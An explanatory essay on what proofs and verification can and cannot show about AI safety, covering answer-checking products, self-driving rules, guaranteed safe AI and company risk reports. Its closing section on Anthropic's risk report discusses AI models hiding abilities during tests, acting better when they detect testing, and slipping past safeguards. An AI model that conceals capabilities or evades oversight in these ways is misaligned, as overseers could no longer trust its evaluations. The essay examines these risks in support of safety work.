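To prove that an AI model is honest, someone would first have to define mathematically what the model takes to be true, so that a prover could compare it with the model's output. Helpfulness depends on what the user wanted, which the user may not have expressed well. Proposals to prove that a general AI is safe have to supply definitions like these. In practice, developers mostly rely on training with human feedback, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such training doesn't yet have provable guarantees.

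Misuse is even harder to define because it depends on who is asking. The same correct answer about a drug's lethal dose helps a nurse prevent an overdose and a poisoner cause one. BEAVER's check examines only the reply, so it gives the same result in both cases. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and claim only that their bounds are correct for whichever check the user chooses.

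## What does it mean when a chatbot's answers are "verified"?

A bank can write down who qualifies for a mortgage, even though nobody can fully define a harmless answer. Several companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Pramaana Labs and Imandra, therefore sell products that check a chatbot's answers against written rules. People or an AI model first encode the rules as logic. When a customer asks a question, an AI model translates the question and the chatbot's answer into the same logic. The only step that is a proof is the last, in which a solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) decides whether the answer follows from the rules.

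### A mortgage question, step by step

*Prove It, Part 1* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), a sales article for start-ups, describes a hypothetical lender whose chatbot tells a customer that 8 percent down is enough for a conventional mortgage, when the lender's policy requires 20 percent. The sequel, *Prove It, Part 2* (2026), shows how AWS's product, Automated Reasoning checks, handles a similar answer.

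The lender first uploads its policy document. An AI model extracts variables, such as the down payment and the purchase price, and writes rules that connect them. Under one rule, a mortgage is not conventional if the down payment is below 20 percent of the price. The lender's staff can read and correct the rules.

For example, a customer says they have $30,000 to put down on a $350,000 house, and the chatbot replies that this qualifies for a conventional mortgage. Several AI models separately translate the exchange into three values: down payment 30,000, price 350,000, and mortgage type conventional. If their translations differ, the product reports that the text is ambiguous.

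The solver then calculates that $30,000 is 8.57 percent of $350,000, applies the rule and returns "invalid", along with the rule the answer broke. In general, the solver takes the rules and the facts in the exchange as given. It returns "valid" if the answer is true in every case that fits them, "invalid" if the answer is false in every such case, and "satisfiable" if the answer is true in some and false in others.

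Solvers are good at this kind of work. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by AWS's own researchers An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10 percent tax brings the total to $35.75. A chatbot therefore tells a senior with $35.40 that it isn't enough. But visitors can pay part of the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, although using them cuts the discount to 25 percent. The solver found that buying $15 of credit lowers the total to $35.34, so the senior does have enough. The AI models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both approved the chatbot's answer.

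Even here, the solver's verdict depends on how somebody read the policy when encoding it as rules. The policy taxes the "final expense", which the rules define as the $32.13 the visitor spends. If the park instead taxes the full admission fee of $38.13, the visit costs $35.94 with credits, and the chatbot was right.

### Where errors can enter

The table shows how each step could go wrong for the mortgage lender.

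| Step | Example of an error | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The lender uploads last year's version | No |
| Encoding the rules | The AI model misses an exception on a later page | No |
| The customer's facts | Part of the $30,000 is a loan that the policy doesn't accept | No |
| Translating the exchange | The AI models take all of the customer's savings to be the down payment | No |
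| Solving | A bug in the solver | Yes, if the solver is sound and everything above is right |
| Using the verdict | The lender's app shows the answer despite an "invalid" verdict | No |

An and colleagues ran into encoding errors when they tried AWS's product on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins with a broad statement that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they didn't travel. Much later, it lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The AI model encoded both passages as absolute rules, which contradict each other for those passengers. A checker that didn't look for contradictions could have "proved" both that they get a refund and that they don't. AWS's product does look for them before it declares an answer valid, and it returned "impossible". But if the AI model had left out the exception, there would have been no contradiction,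 and the product would have rejected a correct answer instead of flagging a problem.

Some policies can't be encoded correctly until someone decides what they mean. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether this covers passengers who flew anyway, and only the airline can decide. Staff may also find it hard to check the encoding of a long policy, since An and colleagues got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from one 274-page document.

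Translating each question and answer into logic can fail in the same ways as other autoformalization. Requiring several AI models to agree should catch random slips, but not a misreading they all share. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose another check. They translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tried this on the Texas Transportation Code.

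A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". This may count as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. According to the guide, the product also only reports its findings and never blocks an answer, so the customer's own software has to act on them.

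AWS sells a related product that checks what an AI agent does instead of what it writes. According to Buliani and colleagues, every request the agent makes to another system passes through a gateway that applies fixed rules. A request for a $500 refund already has a precise format, so no AI model has to interpret it. A rule that caps refunds at $100 will block the request even if a customer has tricked the agent into making it. This guarantee is stronger because it doesn't depend on a translation when the gateway checks a request, though the agent could still pay $90 to someone who isn't entitled to it.

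### What Amazon's 99 percent measures

AWS launched Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025 with a post titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which doesn't define the 99% figure. In another announcement that month, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". It was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

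The published research behind the product uses a measure that An and colleagues call soundness. (Unlike the soundness of a proof checker, this is a rate.)

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all answers checked}}$$

The researchers started from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents with answers written by people. They made wrong answers by altering right ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. This gave 377 right answers and 186 that the checker should not approve. They ran the checker on each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions in all.

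| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Decisions that were not wrong approvals | 1,679 of 1,689 (99.4%) |
| Precision | Approved answers that were right | 169 of 179 (94.4%) |
| Recall | Right answers that the checker approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| False-positive rate | Wrong answers that the checker approved | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy, in the usual sense | Decisions that were correct | 717 of 1,689 (42%) |

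The product does exceed 99 percent on one measure, but "accuracy" is a very misleading name for it. "Accuracy at detecting correct responses" is no better, because it suggests recall, the share of correct responses that the checker approves, which was only about 15 percent.

Buliani and colleagues make a different claim, that when the product flagged an answer as valid, the flag was correct over 99 percent of the time. This measure is called precision. An and colleagues report a precision of 94.4 percent, and the first version of their paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), reported 92.6 percent. AWS may have a better result that it hasn't published, but the published results don't support the claim.

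An and colleagues prefer soundness because their customers, who run chatbots that handle thousands of requests a day, reasonably want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. Precision is more useful to a borrower who has just received a "verified" answer, since it gives the chance that an approved answer is right.

Soundness is also easy to score well on. A checker that approves nothing scores 100 percent. An and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore report recall. The score depends on the chatbot's accuracy too. If a chatbot is wrong 1 percent of the time, a checker that approves everything it writes scores 99 percent.

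It isn't clear from this test how much the formal logic adds. An and colleagues also tried a panel of three AI judges that approved an answer only when all three agreed. Of the 396 answers the panel approved, 30 (7.6 percent) were wrong, compared with 5.6 percent for AWS's product. With so few errors, that difference could easily be chance, and the panel approved more than twice as many right answers. But the logic also makes approvals easier to check, because each comes with the translation and the rules that justify it. An outsider can repeat the solver's work and see how the product translated the answer. An AI judge offers only an explanation, which may be wrong, as with the park.

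An and colleagues acknowledge that real chatbots may make subtler mistakes than the ones they created for the test data. They also have not released their altered version of the data, so outsiders can't rerun the test.

However, nobody had corrected the encoded rules by hand, which seems to help a lot. After several person-hours of corrections to the rules for Ryanair's policy, the checker approved 20 of 44 right answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from 2. That is encouraging, but 18 wrong answers is a small sample. A checker that approves 15 percent of wrong answers would still have about a 5 percent chance of rejecting all 18. The researchers had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules.

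### Three ways to read 99 percent

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and the checker approves half of the right ones. A buyer who hears "99 percent" could interpret it in at least three ways.

| What the 1 percent refers to | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that slip through | 1 | 451 | 0.2% |
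| Approved answers that are wrong | 4 or 5 | About 455 | 1% |
| All answers checked, as in Amazon's research | 10 | 460 | 2.2% |

A vendor could advertise the same figure in all three cases, even though the number of wrong answers that reach customers varies tenfold. In each case, the checker also withholds more than half of the answers, most of them right. If it approved only 15 percent of the right answers, as in AWS's benchmark, 10 of the 145 approved answers, or about 7 percent, could be wrong under Amazon's definition. An error rate means little unless the vendor also reports coverage, the share of answers that the checker approves.

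Coverage also affects cost. Buliani and colleagues estimate that automatically checking 100,000 short answers costs $13.60, while human reviewers, at 50 answers an hour and $40 an hour, would cost $80,000. But somebody or something has to deal with the answers that the checker doesn't approve, which were 89 percent of the total in the benchmark. If people reviewed that share of the 100,000, the bill would still be about $71,500.

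When an answer isn't approved, AWS prefers to send the problems the checker found back to the chatbot and have it try again. An and colleagues report that on real company policies, three rounds of this raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent. But rewriting also gives the chatbot more chances to produce a wrong answer that the checker misses. In another experiment, they used 14 questions that the source documents could not answer. The checker eventually approved an answer to one of them, while rival methods approved answers to between 9 and all 14.

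### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Lawyers have already had a dispute of this kind over AI research tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve real legal documents and have an AI model answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University (2024), tested these tools on more than 200 legal questions, some based on a false premise, following a plan registered in advance. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

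LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool did so on about 33 percent. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43 percent, so the products were an improvement but still far from free of hallucinations.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions, but their coverage differed greatly. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent. If incomplete answers are excluded, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinations, compared with more than two-fifths of Ask Practical Law AI's.

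Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed the Westlaw tool was about 90 percent accurate on the kinds of questions its customers ask. LexisNexis replied that its promise applied to linked citations, which a user can follow to a real document. That promise is probably narrower than many lawyers assumed, because a real case may not support the sentence that cites it. Both companies have changed their products since 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the current versions.

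### Pramaana's claim never to have been wrong

When it announced $27 million in funding in June 2026, Pramaana Labs wrote of its system, "It has never produced a confidently wrong verified answer." The system works much like Amazon's but uses Lean. SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026) reports that it restates a question as a formal claim and either returns a proof or points to the rule that the claim breaks. It withholds any answer that it cannot prove. BoldCap, one of the company's investors, goes further in *The Hardest Problems Aren’t Unsolvable. They’re Unformalized*, promising that when the system answers, "it is provably right".

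The system can prove only that an answer follows from Pramaana's version of the tax code and its version of the customer's situation. Suppose a freelance designer asks whether she can deduct the cost of her home office. American tax law generally requires her to use the space regularly and exclusively for business. If her children sometimes do their homework there, somebody has to decide whether the use is still exclusive. The proof takes that decision as given, so it is equally valid whichever way the decision went.

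"Wrong" in Pramaana's claim could therefore mean two things. If it means that Lean has never accepted an invalid proof, the claim is probably true, but it would be true of almost any product that uses Lean and has no bearing on whether customers pay the right tax. If it means that no verified answer has ever conflicted with the law, the claim is impressive, but Pramaana can support it only if someone has compared the answers with the law.

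Pramaana's announcement doesn't give the number of verified answers or describe how anyone checked them. A record without errors means much more after 3,000 answers than after 30. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives a handy rule:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a tester checks 30 answers and finds no errors, they can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 10 percent. It takes 300 error-free answers to lower that limit to 1 percent and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the answers are reasonably independent. If Pramaana encoded one rule wrongly, every answer that uses the rule may be wrong, so 300 questions about the same deduction test little more than one rule.

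Waiting for complaints is not an adequate check either. A taxpayer who misses a deduction because of a wrong answer may never find out.

For a convincing test, tax professionals who had no part in encoding the rules could collect 1,000 questions from real clients, including some with missing facts, and agree on the answers before seeing Pramaana's. The company would commit to one version of its system in advance and let the testers ask each question once. For each area of tax law, the testers would publish how many answers the system proved and got right, how many it proved and got wrong, and how many questions it refused to answer. If it proved 400 answers and none was wrong, its error rate on verified answers to similar questions would very likely be below 1 percent.

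The number of refusals could be large. The Next Web's *Pramaana Labs raised $27M to wrap AI in mathematical proof* (June 2026) described encoding the rules as the hard part, with most of the work still to come. A system that has encoded only the simplest parts of the tax code could have a perfect record and still be unable to help with the questions people hire accountants to answer.

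## Can a proof show that an AI is safe in the real world?

A tax answer only has to follow from written rules, but an AI that drives a car also has to deal with brakes, rain and other drivers. In 2017 Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for driving. The rules don't depend on how the car's software reaches its decisions, so they can apply to a car that plans its route with a neural network.

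*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) explains why Mobileye wanted a proof. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving, and the paper assumes that the public will want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Testing for one fatal accident in a billion hours would take a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software. This is probably an underestimate, because by the 3/*n* rule that applies to Pramaana's record, it would take about three billion hours without a fatal accident to be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low.

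Simulated driving is cheaper, but somebody has to show that the simulator is realistic. A simulator that accurately predicts accidents for one version of the software may fail on the next if the new version very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers in a way nobody simulated.

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model aims to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident. It doesn't promise that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it. The only sure way to avoid that situation is not to drive. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

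### The safe following distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction, RSS defines the smallest safe gap as

$$d = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols mean:

- *v_r* and *v_f*: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- *ρ*: the time the rear car takes to respond
- *a*: the most the rear car will accelerate during that time
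- *b*_min: the least braking the rear car will then apply
- *b*_max: the hardest the front car will brake

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is one second, *a* is 3 m/s², *b*_min is 4 m/s² and *b*_max is 8 m/s². In the worst case, the front car brakes at 8 m/s² just as the rear car starts accelerating at 3 m/s². The rear car travels 31.5 metres and reaches 33 metres per second before it starts braking, then needs another 136.1 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the safe gap is 31.5 + 136.1 − 56.3, or about 111 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 181.5 metres to stop once it starts braking, and the safe gap grows to about 157 metres.

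The proof that a car can always avoid hitting the one in front starts with a single emergency stop. Once the front car is slower, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped, so it is smallest at either the start or the end. The formula ensures that some gap remains at the end.

The rest of the proof extends this to a whole journey. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*. The rear car then has time *ρ* to respond, after which it must brake by at least *b*_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe. By induction, every dangerous period therefore ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the rear car stopped. When several cars are nearby, the car calculates the acceleration limit each one imposes and follows the strictest.

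Mobileye published this proof as ordinary mathematics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that the company had not expressed its rules in formal logic, so nobody could use logic to work out their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly fixed this. It used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to prove that no collisions occur in movement along the road. It also derived Python code from the formal model and compared the model with simulated driving, which is a sensible test of the assumptions.

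### What the driving proof assumes

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on the numbers it assumes. The table shows what happens when a car keeps the 111-metre gap and one assumption is false. Each row describes the worst case, in which the rear car is accelerating when the front car brakes.

| Assumption | What really happens | Speed at which the rear car hits the front one |
|---|---|---|
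| The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | It brakes at 10 | 34 km/h |
| The sensors measure the gap correctly | The gap is really 90 metres | 47 km/h |
| The rear car can brake at 4 m/s² | Worn tyres limit it to 3 | 59 km/h |
| The rear car responds within one second | It takes two | 79 km/h |

The danger on a slippery road comes when the front car has better grip than the rear one. If neither car can brake harder than 3 m/s², the safe gap is only 63 metres.

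Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye acknowledge that if the front car brakes harder than *b*_max, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. A company could make the assumption safer by raising *b*_max, but the car would then have to keep a longer gap. With no limit on the front car's braking, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 168 metres. In heavy traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap like that. The researchers therefore want regulators to choose the values. That seems right, since the choice is between safety and the flow of traffic, which no theorem can settle.

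The following-distance proof also assumes that the car has detected the vehicle in front. The paper deals with perception separately, using statistics, and estimates that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate it. That is far less than a billion hours because the car has at least two separate systems for detecting each object. If each system missed something dangerous in one hour out of every 32,000, both would miss it in about one hour in a billion. But this is true only if their failures are independent, and thick fog or an unusual vehicle could make both fail at once.

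"Never causes an accident" is also a weaker promise than many passengers would expect. It depends on Mobileye's interpretation of who is to blame, and a car that follows RSS perfectly can still be in a fatal crash.

### Proposals for general AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, proposed something much more ambitious in 2023. They argued that provably safe systems were the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a general scheme, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

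- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

RSS has the same structure on a small scale. Its world model is the equations of motion and the limits on braking, its specification is that the car never hits the one in front, and its proof is the induction.

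The scheme can use a separate program, often called a gatekeeper, to check each plan the AI proposes and allow only those that come with a valid proof. This avoids the need to analyse a neural network's weights, where proofs have mostly covered the effects of small changes to an image. The AI doesn't have to be reliable, because the gatekeeper checks its proofs, just as Lean checks a proof regardless of who wrote it.

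A specification for the real world will usually have to limit the probability of harm, because almost any action carries some risk. One option is to compare the AI's action with doing nothing:

$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \text{the AI acts}) - P_M(\text{harm} \mid \text{it does nothing}) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *P_M* is the probability according to the world model. If each of these probabilities could be off by as much as *η*, the real increase in risk could be as high as *ε* + 2*η*. Suppose a company proves that *ε* is one in a billion, but each probability in its world model could be off by one in a thousand. The proof then guarantees only that the AI raises the probability of harm by no more than about one in 500. The theorem would still be correct, and the company could still advertise "one in a billion".

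### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest public test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. His successor as director, Nora Ammann, published a new plan on 20 May 2026.

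ARIA's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which sets out the new plan, gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

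The programme's first application is cybersecurity. ARIA offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to teams that would build defences verified with AI, and £2 million to £3 million for a team to attack them. Paying for an attack is a good idea because attackers look for whatever the proofs have left out. The programme plans to move on to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools improve. It ends in late 2027.

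ARIA's new plan is still ambitious, since it calls for a common mathematical language that can describe software, machinery, chance events and neural networks together. But its near-term goal is now much closer to seL4 than to a proof that an AI is safe in general. Ammann also acknowledges that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. The plan also leaves open how far the programme's own results depend on AI systems staying reasonably aligned and reliable, even though nobody has to trust them blindly.

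### The case against a provably safe AI

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects to the larger ambition of proving that an AI is safe in the real world. Like Fetzer, he starts from the fact that proofs apply to symbols, but he is more concerned with how little of the world anyone can describe precisely.

His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

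Biology is much harder. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that machines for making DNA could come with proofs of safety. Dickson argues that to predict precisely how a new virus affects people, a prover would need something like a simulation of a whole human body over several years. In 2022, the state of the art was a simulation of one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The prover would also need data about the body. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

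Some harms are difficult even to define. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a specification of "misinformation" can't simply require every statement to be true. A prover would also need to predict where the photograph would appear and how people there would interpret it.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that a company with a world model still has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather the company spent the time working out directly what could go wrong and why. He also thinks the proposal's DNA machines would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

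### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro answered Dickson in an online discussion. He said that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He also denied that a proof about a physical system requires a simulation. Omohundro uses the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight bouncing on a spring. Without friction, its total energy *E* never changes:

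$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

Here *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point. The first term can't be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). This can be proved without calculating where the weight is at any particular moment. ARIA hopes to use a more advanced version of this idea for machines controlled by neural networks. An AI searches for a quantity, like energy, that can be used to prove the system stays within safe limits, and a small, trusted program checks the proof.

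This is a good answer to Dickson's point about simulation, but it doesn't solve the problem of biology. The spring argument works because somebody knows the equation and has measured *k*. Nobody has an equation for what an unfamiliar virus does to a person. Omohundro also argues that known physics covers everything in everyday life. That may well be true, but engineers can't calculate the course of an infection from particle physics. They would have to rely on approximations and measurements, and the errors in both would carry over into the proof.

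A better defence, made in a comment published with Dickson's post, is that he exaggerates what the proposals require. One of their examples is a DNA machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Proving this is much easier than proving that every sequence the machine makes is harmless. The theorem might be that the machine's software refuses any order that matches a fixed list of sequences. Engineers could probably prove that today, but the theorem would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. A manufacturer that advertised "provably cannot make pathogens" would therefore be claiming more than it had proved.

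Dickson raises another problem that would affect even the easier theorem. A buyer has to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden switch or faulty part. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical products would require continual inspections. Hardware attestation can help verify the software, but it can't detect a swapped pump. Ammann lists the same problem among the questions ARIA still has to answer.

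Omohundro has a narrower goal than many of his critics suppose. He mainly wants to protect computers, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, and to put firm controls on the chips that AI runs on. These systems are engineered and have definable boundaries, so the objections about biology are weaker here. But somebody still has to define the attacks. Proving that a program will never harm anything else is also much harder than proving that it will behave as intended. An AI agent might send an ordinary request to another company's database and trigger a bug that nobody knew about. To rule that out, a proof would need a world model that includes the other company's software and its bugs.

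### The 2025 impossibility theorem

In September 2025, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. Quoted alone, that sounds as if it ends the discussion. But the theorem uses these words in a special sense:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
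- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if, for every problem that a person can provably solve, it has at least some chance of finding the solution.

The simplest version of the proof concerns an AI, *A*, that is given programs and answers whether they always finish. Someone writes a program *G* that runs *A* on *G*'s own code. If *A* answers that *G* always finishes, *G* loops forever. If *A* gives any other answer, *G* stops at once.

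If *A* answered that *G* always finishes, *G* would run forever and the answer would be false. A safe *A* can therefore never give that answer, so *G* stops at once and does always finish. Anyone who trusts *A* to be safe can use this argument to prove that *G* always finishes, but *A* can never give that answer. The proof depends on assuming that *A* is safe, because an unsafe *A* might give the false answer and send *G* into its loop.

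The proof is correct and closely follows the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of logic and computation. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through networks. They also prove a similar limit for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of certain answers. They stress that looser definitions of safety and trust may be good enough in practice.

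The theorem has little bearing on whether an AI will hurt anyone. Under its definition of safety, a chatbot that answers every question with "don't know" is safe, and so is one that gives a murderer accurate advice about poisons. A system also fails to count as an AGI because of a single puzzle built around its own answers, even if it outperforms people at everything else. A second AI that trusted the first could solve that puzzle easily.

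The theorem doesn't refute guaranteed safe AI either, because a gatekeeper that rejects every plan without a valid proof is allowed to reject some good ones. The theorem does refute an advertisement claiming that an AI never errs, that customers can assume it never errs, and that it can solve every problem a person can.

In June 2026, the American standards agency NIST announced another proof that applies Gödel's logic to AI (NIST, 2026). NIST presents it as support for continually monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. This is sensible advice for buyers of "provably safe" products, because the assumptions behind a proof can stop being true after the sale.

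### Software around the AI

Both sides agree on the value of proving things about the ordinary software that AI systems depend on. Dickson thinks code verification will become more valuable as AI starts to run power plants and water treatment works. Hatfield-Dodds also supports it, as one approach among several. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists some useful properties to prove: that an AI agent can reach only approved systems, that sensitive processes stay isolated, and that limits on copying data out of a system hold. It also says that verification can't remove every risk.

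*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA cybersecurity project that aims to prove the correctness of software that serves language models to customers. A provider often handles several customers' requests on one graphics processor, so a bug could expose one customer's data to another or bring the service down for everyone. To save time and memory, the software also uses complicated shortcuts, such as reusing earlier work when two requests begin with the same text. Keystone's researchers want to prove that the software, even with these shortcuts, computes what a simple mathematical description requires. That description can be exact because it covers only the calculations, not their effects on the world.

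Even with these proofs, an attacker can still exploit a side channel or a difference between the specification and the world, as *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* notes. The AI can also do harm without breaking any of the proved rules. For example, a hospital might prove that its AI agent can reach only the appointment system. The agent then can't steal patients' scans, but it can still cancel an urgent operation.

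Some supporters of formal methods would go further and have AI write verified software to do the jobs that general AI would otherwise do. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this would work, because he expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written rules at the tasks it does best and companies to keep using it. Limiting an AI to giving advice also adds little protection, since a programmer can write a short loop that prompts it for the best next action and carries out the answer.

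## How should a safety claim be judged when nothing has been proved?

No company has proved that a general-purpose AI model is safe, though developers often describe their models as safe. They support this claim with tests, records of how the models have behaved in use, and an argument that connects this evidence to the claim. A proof checker can't verify such an argument, so readers have to judge it themselves.

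### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have long written them. A safety case divides a broad claim, such as "the crew can escape a fire", into narrower ones, such as "the alarms work" and "the escape routes stay clear of smoke". Each narrow claim needs its own evidence, perhaps a test or an inspection record. A critic who doubts the conclusion can then look for the claim that fails.

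A company risk report applies much the same method to all of a company's AI models as of a certain date, and usually ends with a rating. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for rules the company might later adopt. They concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

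Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is far longer, at 186 pages. Its first and most detailed part concerns misalignment, which roughly means reasoning by an AI model that an informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects behaviour in many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in circumstances rare enough for testers to miss ("context-dependent"). The total risk is the sum over these three kinds:

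$$\text{risk} = \sum_{i} p_i \times h_i \times u_i$$

Here *p* is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure its terms. Anthropic instead supports its estimates with eight qualitative claims. The table lists four of them with Mowshowitz's objections.

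| Anthropic's claim | Main support | Mowshowitz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| The AI models probably can't do much in secret | They did badly at hidden reasoning and hidden actions in tests | An AI model with such abilities might also conceal them in tests |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier AI models and training, and an assessment of the current ones | An AI model that recognises a test may behave better during it |
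| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | An AI model would have to reason at length about its plan, and someone would catch it | Anthropic has already overlooked serious incidents |
| The list of threats is sufficient | Eight specific ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe | The real danger may be something nobody listed |

The claims also depend on one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5 percent chance of hidden misalignment and that safeguards would miss 10 percent of the harm. Multiplying the two gives 0.5 percent. If the AI model were good at acting in secret, the figures might be 30 percent and 80 percent, which gives 24 percent. Even if there is only a 10 percent chance that the model has this ability, that case accounts for more than four-fifths of the total risk. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic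 accepts that if its first claim is false, many of the others fail too.

### Safety-washing and the benchmark problem

Safety-washing means presenting work or products as improving safety more than the evidence supports. The word comes from "greenwashing", the environmental movement's term for exaggerating how green a company is.

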